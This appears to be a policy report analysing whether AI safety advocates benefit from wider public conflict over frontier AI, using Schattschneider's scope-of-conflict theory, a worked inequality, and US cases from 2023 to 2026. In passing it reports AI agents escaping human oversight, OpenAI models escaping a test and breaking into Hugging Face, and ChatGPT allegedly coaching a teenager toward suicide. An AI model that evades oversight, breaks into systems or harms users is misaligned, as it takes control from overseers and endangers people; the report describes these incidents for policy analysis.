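# Whether AI safety advocates gain or lose from widening public conflict over frontier AI

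## The people, proposals and terms in the dispute over frontier AI

Since 2023 Americans have argued in public about what rules, if any, should bind the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At first, most of the participants were researchers, executives and policy specialists. By the end of 2026 senators, nurses' unions, climate groups and wealthy political donors had joined them. People who want binding safeguards disagree about whether this growth has helped them. An old rule in political science is that the weaker side in a dispute gains when more people join, which would be a reason to welcome the newcomers. But the newcomers have their own demands, which may differ from those of the first advocates.

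### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike specialized systems, which do one job.

It is harder to say where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold for computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology does. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, 2025). A developer can calculate that number before training starts, but a fixed threshold can drift away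 from the real frontier, so the law also requires a state agency to review the definition every year. This trade-off concerns technical precision, meaning how closely a rule's wording matches the systems and risks it targets.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Safety advocates worry most about misuse and malfunction on a catastrophic scale. By the end of 2025, the evidence on misuse was fairly concrete. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control is a more speculative fear. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In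 February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer, AI agents escaped human oversight in several incidents. People regained control, but the incidents made the fear less hypothetical.

California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also have contributed in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

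Safety advocates are the people and groups who seek binding safeguards against catastrophic harm from frontier AI, whether they work inside institutions or campaign in public. This definition is narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should cover every harm from AI systems, including bias, breaches of privacy and economic harm, and they criticize its researchers for often talking as if only catastrophe counted. They may well be right about the research field. But the narrow sense is more useful for working out who gained from a political fight, because people with different worries about AI, such as a nurse who distrusts hospital software and a researcher who fears engineered pandemics, can march together and still want different laws.

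### Who takes part

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an early account of the dispute published on Schneier on Security, divided the participants into "doomsayers" who feared extinction, "reformers" concerned with present harms such as racist policing software, and "warriors" who spoke of national security and competition with China. It did not count the general public as a faction. The dispute now involves more groups than these three.

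AI companies and their investors have the most at stake commercially, but they do not act as a bloc. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 urging companies to slow frontier development, and OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal. Venture capitalists and AI executives fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them).

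Safety research and policy groups, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, study the risks of frontier AI and try to persuade decision-makers. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they did this largely in private for years, partly because they feared that publicity would set off the race they hoped to prevent. Some have since begun appealing to the public.

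Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop the AI Race want development to stop, and their crowds have been modest. Transformer estimated that Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that a PauseAI rally on November 21 drew about 1,000. The two events had different organizers and the counts are rough, so they are weak evidence of growth. Other groups work through elections. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation.

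The officials who write or block the rules are also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was dismissive of Amodei's essay when it appeared.

The wider public is everyone else, including voters, workers, parents and people who live near a proposed data center. Most watch the dispute or ignore it, but some now take part through organizations they joined for other reasons. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's campaign page for a walkout on October 20, 2026, lists National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March as partners, alongside Stop the AI Race.

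### What safety advocates propose

The main proposals run from duties to disclose information up to a complete stop:

- Incident reporting. A company must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong with a model. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Published safety plans. A company sets out how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, mostly as a voluntary practice. California now requires them from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
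- Outside audits. Independent assessors examine a company's safety and security practices, the arrangement that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out to make rigorous. In 2024 a California Assembly committee considered amendments to an earlier bill that would have required audits from 2028.
- Licensing. A company would need the government's permission before it trained or released a sufficiently powerful model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug.
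- A halt to development. Versions differ a good deal. Stop the AI Race asked chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company paused too. Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now", with no such condition.

Disclosure rules let a company build what it likes as long as it reports what it is doing. Audits can leave it just as free, unless failing one has consequences. Licensing and halts remove some decisions from the company's control. A ban, halt or moratorium is a blunt restriction if it does not distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. A moratorium on all data centers is blunt in this sense, but a pause on training runs above a stated size is fairly precise.

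The same label can cover different proposals. After the November 2026 elections, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The coalition hoped for more attention to consumer protection and to access to the technology's benefits. A licensing advocate could also call for "AI safety standards" and mean something far more restrictive.

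### Scope, sides and salience

The scope of conflict is the set of people and groups taking part in a dispute, rather than watching or ignoring it. Expansion is the entry of new participants, whether or not anyone planned it. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) argued that each new participant changes the conflict. In his example, Tom and Dick have a conflict and Harry steps in, which makes it a different conflict whatever Harry does.

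Suppose a bar owner asks the town council for permission to stay open until two in the morning, and two couples who live upstairs object. The scope of the conflict is eleven people: the owner, the four neighbors, a licensing officer and five councillors. Three of the councillors like the owner's plan, so the neighbors would lose if the council voted tonight. The neighbors are therefore the weaker side, meaning the side that would lose if the present participants settled the dispute among themselves.

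The licensing officer always phones the owner before drafting anything, so the owner is an insider, someone officials regularly consult while making a decision. The neighbors are outsiders, who have to apply pressure from beyond that circle with letters and leaflets. Marsh, Toke and colleagues credit both terms to Wyn Grant in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*. Being an outsider is different from being the weaker side, though the two often go together. If the officer phoned the neighbors as well, they would be insiders and would still lose by three votes to two.

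Then the local paper runs a story. Parents from a nearby school come to the next meeting, and the owner of a rival bar comes uninvited. The conflict has expanded. Its subject may also have changed, since the parents want no bar on the street at all, while the neighbors like having one that stays open until eleven.

Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's votes and attention, as distinct from what they think about it. Most people in a town might favor early closing and still choose their councillors on rents and roads. The same can happen with AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. That figure measures opinion, but a candidate who opposes guardrails would also need to know how many of those people would change their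 vote over the issue.

### Four meanings of "gain"

A claim that safety advocates are winning could refer to access to decision-makers, public attention, laws passed or lower risk. Advocates have access when officials or executives consult them while a decision is still open. Public attention covers news stories, conversations and campaign speeches, including hostile ones. Laws passed are the easiest to count. Lower risk, the advocates' ultimate goal, means that catastrophic harm has become less likely or less severe, which nobody can observe directly.

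An advocate can gain on one of these and lose on another. Suppose a researcher who comments on draft bills for a Senate committee goes on television to demand a halt to AI development. The appearance reaches millions of people, but the committee's staff stop sending drafts. The researcher has gained attention and lost access. Whether the trade was worth making depends on how much the comments were changing the bills and whether any viewers took action afterwards.

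AI can also attract attention without new laws following. In December 2026, Newsweek reported that AI bills were still in committee, even though AI had just been a midterm campaign issue and Sanders had declared a national emergency over it.

The gap between passing a law and reducing risk is the hardest to judge. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans, so a developer could have complied by honestly describing a poor plan. Such a law still has value because published plans give critics and later legislators information they can use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to build evidence for future regulation. But any reduction in risk comes later and indirectly. Risk might also fall without a new law, as when developers added safeguards against weapons misuse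 in 2025.

The question is whether the widening of the dispute left safety advocates better or worse off on these four counts between 2023, when governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the end of 2026. "Better off" here means better off than if the dispute had stayed among specialists, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. A law that passed after a protest might have passed without it, and one that failed might have failed anyway, with less attention. Older disputes, especially the one over nuclear power, are useful for comparison because their later consequences are on record.

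### Why most of the evidence is American

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have their headquarters in the United States, so American law applies to them most directly. Congress has left frontier AI largely unregulated, which is why Brookings calls California "the test bed for frontier model governance." State laws make preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, more consequential. American elections are also well documented through polls, candidates' pledges and campaign spending.

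There is less to study in many other countries. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 of them using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing AI incidents.

Schattschneider's theory, like the evidence, is biased toward the United States. He thought the separation of powers and two-chamber legislatures widen conflicts because the delays they cause give people opportunities to agitate. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can often decide faster and leave outsiders fewer such opportunities. American results may therefore be a poor guide to Britain, where, as Mills reports, the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped bring hundreds of people onto the streets of London over AI on December 5, 2026.

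## When a wider fight helps the weaker side

### Schattschneider's rule

Schattschneider developed his 1957 argument into a book, *The Semisovereign People* (1960), which models politics as a street fight in which a few people fight while a larger crowd watches. According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, a fighter who is about to lose can call on the onlookers for help and win if enough of them join in. The outcome therefore depends on how far the audience joins in, and a prediction based only on the original fighters can be wrong.

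A wider fight can help the weaker side because newcomers are very unlikely to divide in the same proportions as the first participants, so their arrival shifts the balance. The side that is ahead has little reason to want that. Schattschneider noted in 1957 that people can fix the outcome of a conflict in advance by keeping it so narrow that everyone knows the balance of forces, and that appeals to privacy, localism and free enterprise help keep others out. The side that is behind will lose anyway if nothing changes, so it has more reason to risk bringing in newcomers.

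This claim is more modest than the popular version, in which the weaker side gains when more people join. Here, the weaker side has a motive for widening the fight, but the newcomers may not be friendly or want the same things. In a passage that Wikisum quotes, the book warns that expansion may have consequences "extremely distasteful to the original participants." The example is the Democratic Party, which grew enormously after 1932 and then had to contend with a conflict between its old organizations and the new arrivals.

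Schattschneider offered little evidence for any of this, and told the 1957 audience that a point of view "is not something that can be proved." Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero (2007) tried to test his argument in *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*. They took six American states that considered workplace smoking laws between 1992 and 2003, counted the people from outside the legislature who testified, and scored each state's law on how well it protected people from smoke. Utah had the most outside participants, 65, and the strongest law. Louisiana had three and the weakest. The other four states fell roughly in order between them, except that Florida, with 42 participants, had a much weaker law than South Dakota, with 29.

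This evidence mildly supports the rule, but it covers only six states. Apollonio and colleagues point out that the causation may run backwards, since legislators who already favor a strict law may be more willing to hear many witnesses. The witness count also includes both supporters and opponents of the laws. South Dakota's 29 witnesses included lobbyists for two tobacco companies.

### The argument applied to AI

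Applied to frontier AI, the case for welcoming a wider fight needs six premises:

1. Safety advocates are the weaker side.
2. The audience leans toward the advocates, so that most of the people who join will oppose the industry.
3. The audience cares enough to act, by voting on the issue, for example, or turning up to a hearing.
4. Industry money cannot cancel the effect of the newcomers.
5. What results is what the advocates wanted.
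6. The side costs, such as lost access to officials, are smaller than the gains.

People who enter a fight can differ from people who answer a pollster, so the second premise may be less safe than opinion polls make it look. Politicians are one important group of newcomers. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined more than 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments for what members said about AI and work. Most party families, including the mainstream right, the radical right and, on balance, the social democrats, wanted the state to speed up AI's adoption or prepare people for it. Only the radical left mainly favored restricting it. Those speeches concerned jobs rather than catastrophe, so they are an imperfect guide, but they suggest that a legislator who takes up AI for the first time may well side with the industry.

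Schattschneider's own theory gives more reason to doubt the fifth premise than any of the others. In the chapter *The Displacement of Conflicts*, Schattschneider (1960) pictured the public as a circle with a line through it. Moving the line changes both who is on each side and what the sides are fighting about, so former enemies can become allies. If the line divides people who want safeguards against catastrophe from people who don't, the advocates know what a victory would look like. If it divides people who like the AI industry from people who resent it, the advocates' side may be much larger, but its victory might consist of fewer data centers or stronger job protections.

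### An inequality for the advocates' share

The inequality below illustrates how the premises fit together. The inequality and its numbers were invented for this report and are not in Schattschneider.

Suppose industry has strength A and the advocates have strength B, where strength is whatever moves the decision, be it votes, money or expertise. The advocates' share of the total is

s = B / (A + B)

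Newcomers then add strength M. A share p of that opposes industry and the rest supports it. Among the opponents, a share q of the pressure serves the advocates' own proposals, while the remainder pushes for other things. Industry adds strength C in response. The advocates' agenda now has B + pqM behind it, out of a total of A + B + M + C, so its share has risen if

(B + pqM) / (A + B + M + C) > s

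Multiply both sides by the new total. The right-hand side becomes s(A + B) + s(M + C), and s(A + B) is simply B, which cancels with the B on the left. That leaves pqM > s(M + C). Dividing by M gives the condition:

pq > s(1 + C/M)

If industry doesn't respond and every opponent of industry wants exactly what the advocates want, then C = 0 and q = 1, and the condition reduces to p > s. The newcomers only need to favor the advocates more than the existing participants do. A side that starts with a tenth of the strength would gain share even if four newcomers in five sided with industry. This is the popular version of the rule, and under those two assumptions it is nearly always right for a side that is far behind.

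The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Let A = 90 and B = 10, so the advocates start with 10%. Newcomers bring M = 100, doubling the size of the fight. Most of them oppose industry (p = 0.6), but only a fifth of that opposition serves the advocates' proposals (q = 0.2).

| Share of total strength | Before | After, C = 0 | After, C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' own agenda | 10% | 11% | 8.8% |
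| Other opponents of industry | 0% | 24% | 19.2% |
| Industry and its supporters | 90% | 65% | 72% |

With no response from industry, the advocates' agenda rises only from 10% to 11%, even though 60% of the crowd is hostile to industry. With an industry response of C = 50, it falls to 8.8%, while the anti-industry camp as a whole nearly triples its share, to 28%. An observer who looked only at the two camps would miss the advocates' loss.

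The advocates break even at C = 20. Industry can cancel their gain by adding only a fifth of what the newcomers brought, because most of the newcomers' pressure never supported the advocates' agenda. The advocates could also recover by persuasion. At C = 50 they break even if q rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so moving a small number of existing allies toward their proposals would help them as much as a large fall in industry spending.

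### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Strength may not add up the way the formula assumes. One of Louisiana's three outside participants was a tobacco lobbyist who, according to Apollonio and colleagues, rewrote the smoking bill almost alone. A hundred angry parents might have been stronger or weaker than that lobbyist, and there is no obvious common unit for comparing them.

The quantities also affect one another. Leicht, in *the flood*, an essay on political money in AI, argues that spending that is too narrow and too visible galvanizes opponents, in which case a larger C would raise M or p. Leicht also reports that high-profile industry spending has led some candidates to avoid AI altogether, which would lower M. The formula leaves open whether money loses force once voters are watching, a question that research on business power has studied. A can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI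 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to toughen a safety law it had once opposed. That change in the balance did not require a crowd, although public alarm over the incident may have helped.

When a vote decides the outcome, extra support helps the weaker side only if it takes that side past the threshold. The neighbors who objected to the late-night bar were losing by three councillors to two, so a crowd of any size helps them only if it changes a councillor's mind, and changing one is enough to win. In the numerical example, a move from 10% to 11% would be worthless under a simple majority. With p at 0.6 and C at zero, the whole anti-industry camp gains a majority only when M passes 400, four times the strength of all the original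 participants. At C = 50, M must pass 650. The advocates could therefore lose their access in a moderately wider fight and still face a comfortable industry majority.

Newcomers and old supporters may also change their minds. A union member who joined over job losses could come to care about engineered pandemics after a few months of sharing platforms with people who do. Opponents can also divide supporters. Schattschneider described how opponents of the Populists, a radical farmers' movement of the 1890s, revived the antagonism between North and South and so divided the movement's western and southern branches. The advocates themselves might drift toward what their new allies want. That would raise q, but only because the advocates had given up part of their original aim.

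The value of q also depends on what the advocates are trying to do. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would preempt state AI laws, and the advocates want only to stop it. Someone who opposes the bill because it would override a state law on children's chatbots is just as useful to them as someone who fears losing control of AI. Nearly all of the anti-industry pressure serves the advocates' purpose, so q is close to 1 and the 28% is the relevant figure. If they want Congress to pass a licensing scheme for frontier models, most of those allies have no particular reason to help. A wide coalition should therefore be more useful for blocking bills than for passing them.

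### The threat of a wider fight

The prospect of a wider fight can change the outcome even if the fight never widens. Schattschneider observed that intelligent people avoid tests of strength on serious matters "unless they are sure to win." A company that expects to do badly in a wider fight might concede something to prevent it.

In the numerical example with C = 50, the wide fight cuts industry's share from 90% to 72%, and industry has to spend the extra 50 as well. The share going to the advocates' agenda falls from 10% to 8.8%. Both would be better off if they settled beforehand on terms that gave the advocates, say, 15%. Only the other opponents of industry gain from the wide fight. Their share rises from nothing to 19.2%, and a private settlement would leave them out.

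Something like this happened in California in 2026, in a dispute over children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored a bill that technology lobbyists fought and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* recounts. The group responded with *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, promising that it and "millions of parents" would be back, stronger and louder. Its founder, Jim Steyer, then filed a ballot initiative that would have moved the decision from the legislature to all of the state's voters.

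OpenAI answered with its own initiative. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the rival measure contained new bans, and under both, the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, reported that the merged text left out a clause letting families sue AI companies over harm from chatbots, and that both sides said they might withdraw it if lawmakers acted.

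More than two dozen groups outside the deal, including the AI policy group Encode AI, signed a letter asking OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee, according to a report carried by MEXC. They objected that the measure defined harm too narrowly and restricted families' claims. After Common Sense Media met its critics in February, the sponsors put the initiative on hold and turned to the legislature, according to the encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Newsom signed the resulting chatbot law, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law requires age verification, parental controls and crisis support, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. The law followed what sources called intense negotiations with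 OpenAI.

The side that lost in 2025 got a law in 2026 without a public vote. It is uncertain how much the threat of a vote contributed. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly coached him, and his case had also put pressure on OpenAI and the legislature. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that some advocates thought fear of a ban had driven OpenAI to negotiate. A critic quoted in the same article suspected that OpenAI might have wanted the wider fight in order to lock in mild rules, because if voters approved the merged measure, any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The stronger side can also threaten to expand a conflict, particularly if it can afford to draft its own ballot measure.

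A threat also has to be believable. *Contending in Front of an Audience*, a German article on social movements, says that the audience of a conflict is hidden from both sides, so they have to infer its sympathies from signs such as how many people a campaign can mobilize. California's ballot system provides unusually clear signs and a deadline. LAist reported that the merged measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, while MEXC put the number at about 875,000. LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026) described Democratic leaders in June bargaining with interest groups to get controversial measures off the November ballot before time ran out. Congress has no equivalent procedure, so advocates who want federal safeguards have to make a vaguer threat about what voters might do at some later election.

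### Losing by moving up a level

Florida's 1992 smoking law is evidence that a bigger fight does not always favor the weaker side. Tobacco-control advocates had often won in American towns and cities, while the industry had strong ties to state legislators. A statewide debate involves far more people than a local one. Wikisum quotes an example from the 1960 book in which moving a dispute from a village of 1,000 to a state of 3.5 million multiplies its scope by 3,500. Florida's debate also drew the second-largest group of outside participants among the six states that Apollonio and colleagues studied. The law only separated smokers from nonsmokers at work, put no restrictions on bars, and preempted stronger local laws. Advocates who had a stricter local rule, or hoped to win one, were worse off than if the state had never taken up the issue.

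The 42 participants in Florida probably didn't cause this. Louisiana had three participants and got a still weaker law that also preempted local ones, so a smaller hearing in Florida might have gone no better. The damage came from moving the decision to the state capitol, where the industry had more allies. That move raises A along with M, which the inequality doesn't allow for. Apollonio and colleagues don't record which side moved the issue there, and the tobacco industry may have done it deliberately.

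Safety advocates face a similar choice between campaigning in Sacramento and campaigning in Washington. A national campaign for frontier AI rules would have a much larger audience than the California campaign that produced SB 53, but it could still end in a federal law that overrides California's and imposes weaker duties.

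## Whether safety advocates were insiders in 2023 and outsiders by 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, safety advocates roughly went from insiders to outsiders at the White House, but that description fits less well elsewhere. In 2023 a British prime minister and several American senators listened to them. By early 2025 the American vice president was telling an AI summit that he had not come to discuss safety. A fall from insider to outsider would make the advocates the weaker side and give them a reason to want a wider fight. But even in 2023, they did not always win when they had access.

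### 2023: plenty of access, no act of Congress

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits those meetings with two of the field's most notable early successes: the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Other governments then set up their own institutes. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

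No company had to do anything as a result, and the institute could test a model before release only if the developer agreed to hand it over. Sunak also heard from the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who went to Downing Street together in May 2023, months before the summit.

In Washington the advocates had something closer to a permanent presence, which Politico described in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellowships that place technology specialists in government. A nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships, and more than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the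 three chief lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Having a fellow in a senator's office is only weak evidence of influence. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had mentioned considering candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, who worked on biosecurity, had little to do with AI policy. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether to count that fellow as an insider for safety advocates or for the company.

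Licensing is a better test because the advocates asked for something specific. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. In September Alstott testified before a Senate subpanel, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. This was about as much access as an advocate could hope for, but Congress passed neither a licensing law nor any other binding law on frontier models.

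President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. California's SB 53 later used the same threshold. Biden's order was binding, but the next president could revoke it unilaterally.

Throughout this period the companies had at least as much access as the advocates. When Schumer opened a series of Senate forums on AI in September 2023, the chief executives of the largest technology companies attended the first one, which was closed to the press and public. Sam Altman of OpenAI actively advised Washington and had urged Congress to license AI developers.

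The advocates and the companies also overlapped. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and RAND's chief executive was a trustee of Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the forum, worried that licensing would entrench the leading companies, since few others could afford to comply. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy answered that the rules would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. If Raji was right, some of the influence that advocates appeared to have in 2023 belonged to the companies.

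Other companies thought they would lose from such rules and organized against them. By the spring of 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign with help from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had said a year earlier that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know what specific harm a law was supposed to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path."

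The safety advocates of 2023 were insiders, but they were still the weaker side, at least in Congress. They gained the most where one leader could act alone, as Sunak and Biden could, but those gains were also the easiest for a new leader to undo.

### 2025: out of the White House, though not everywhere

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. In February France hosted a successor to the Bletchley meeting and named it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he wanted to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

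The new names are ambiguous evidence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the American change as a break with regulation. The British institute announced that it would not work on bias or free speech, but it kept testing whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Safety advocates in the narrow sense care most about that testing. The British change was therefore a bigger loss for people worried about discriminatory software than for those worried about engineered pandemics.

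In November 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who held the White House post on AI, was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had counted hundreds of groups promoting strict regulation or moratoriums and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognized. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the philanthropic movement behind much of this money, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main fears. That is a good reason to doubt that the donors manufactured the distrust.

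Whether or not the charge was true, it made a liability of the network that had given advocates their access in 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had complained in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was planting people around Washington to distract Congress from present harms. Sacks later made a similar complaint, but he alleged a plot to turn the public against AI.

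Advocates also came under legal pressure. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home and that OpenAI was demanding private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics, and Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Whatever the motive, answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small organization.

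Even so, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored, in September 2025. Advocates who could not get the White House to listen were working with legislators in Sacramento. They had become outsiders only to the federal administration, though it was the most important one for their purposes.

### Leicht's account of why the 2023 approach failed

Writing after the Paris summit, Leicht attributed safety advocates' loss of influence to causes deeper than a change of president. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it, so safety advocates could include their warnings in the explanation. Leicht thinks this stopped working for two reasons. Politicians have since learned about AI, or believe they have, so advocates can no longer shape their first impression. The experts also no longer look neutral. An aide can find out with one search which side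 an expert took on SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and many Republicans associate safety rules with Biden.

Advocates then have to compete as ordinary lobbyists, who need leverage, and Leicht found that the advocates did not have enough. Voters told pollsters that they approved of safety rules but did not rank the subject among their priorities. Republicans treated safety as a Democratic cause while Democrats barely defended it, so advocates suffered retaliation without a party's protection. Quiet bipartisan lawmaking, nicknamed Secret Congress, was still possible, but it suits measures with few tradeoffs. If a rule might slow growth or let China catch up, one party will eventually see an advantage in fighting over it in public.

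Lieu and Obernolte were voicing doubts in the spring of 2024, before Sunak left office that July and Biden the following January. That timing favors Leicht's explanation over the simpler one that the advocates' friends lost power. It favors a third explanation just as much, that industry lobbying worked. Obernolte had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. Leicht's explanation and the lobbying explanation fit together fairly well, because once the rules threatened enough companies, politicians were bound to hear opposing views.

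The advocates did best while the dispute was small, and the first important newcomers to it were IBM, Meta and their allies. This doesn't fit well with the rule that the weaker side gains from a wider fight. Alstott wanted to keep the licensing proposal off the internet, as Schattschneider would have expected of people who thought they were ahead.

Leicht's advice has held up less well than the diagnosis. Leicht warned that relabeling safety as "security" would convince nobody unless the demands changed too. Leicht also advised advocates to pass up certain victories, including state laws and alliances with opponents of data centers, because critics would blame them for every unpopular result. California's SB 53 does not look like that kind of mistake so far, since OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority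 in 2026, but that year AI became a midterm issue and Senator Sanders called for a pause. The essay allowed that an accident could change the politics, but Leicht worried that the first serious one might be a catastrophe that left nobody a chance to learn from it.

### 2026: a powerful model, a break-in and a resignation

The first shift of 2026 came in May, before the summer's accidents. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and might let China catch up.

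Sacks had left the White House post in March, as Curi (2026) reports in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, but he kept his influence. He went on talking to Trump, argued for light regulation and became co-chair of the President's science council. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as Trump's top adviser on AI. Turnover was higher among the officials who ran policy from day to day. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, coordinated the departments and agencies that dealt with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, and she later left too.

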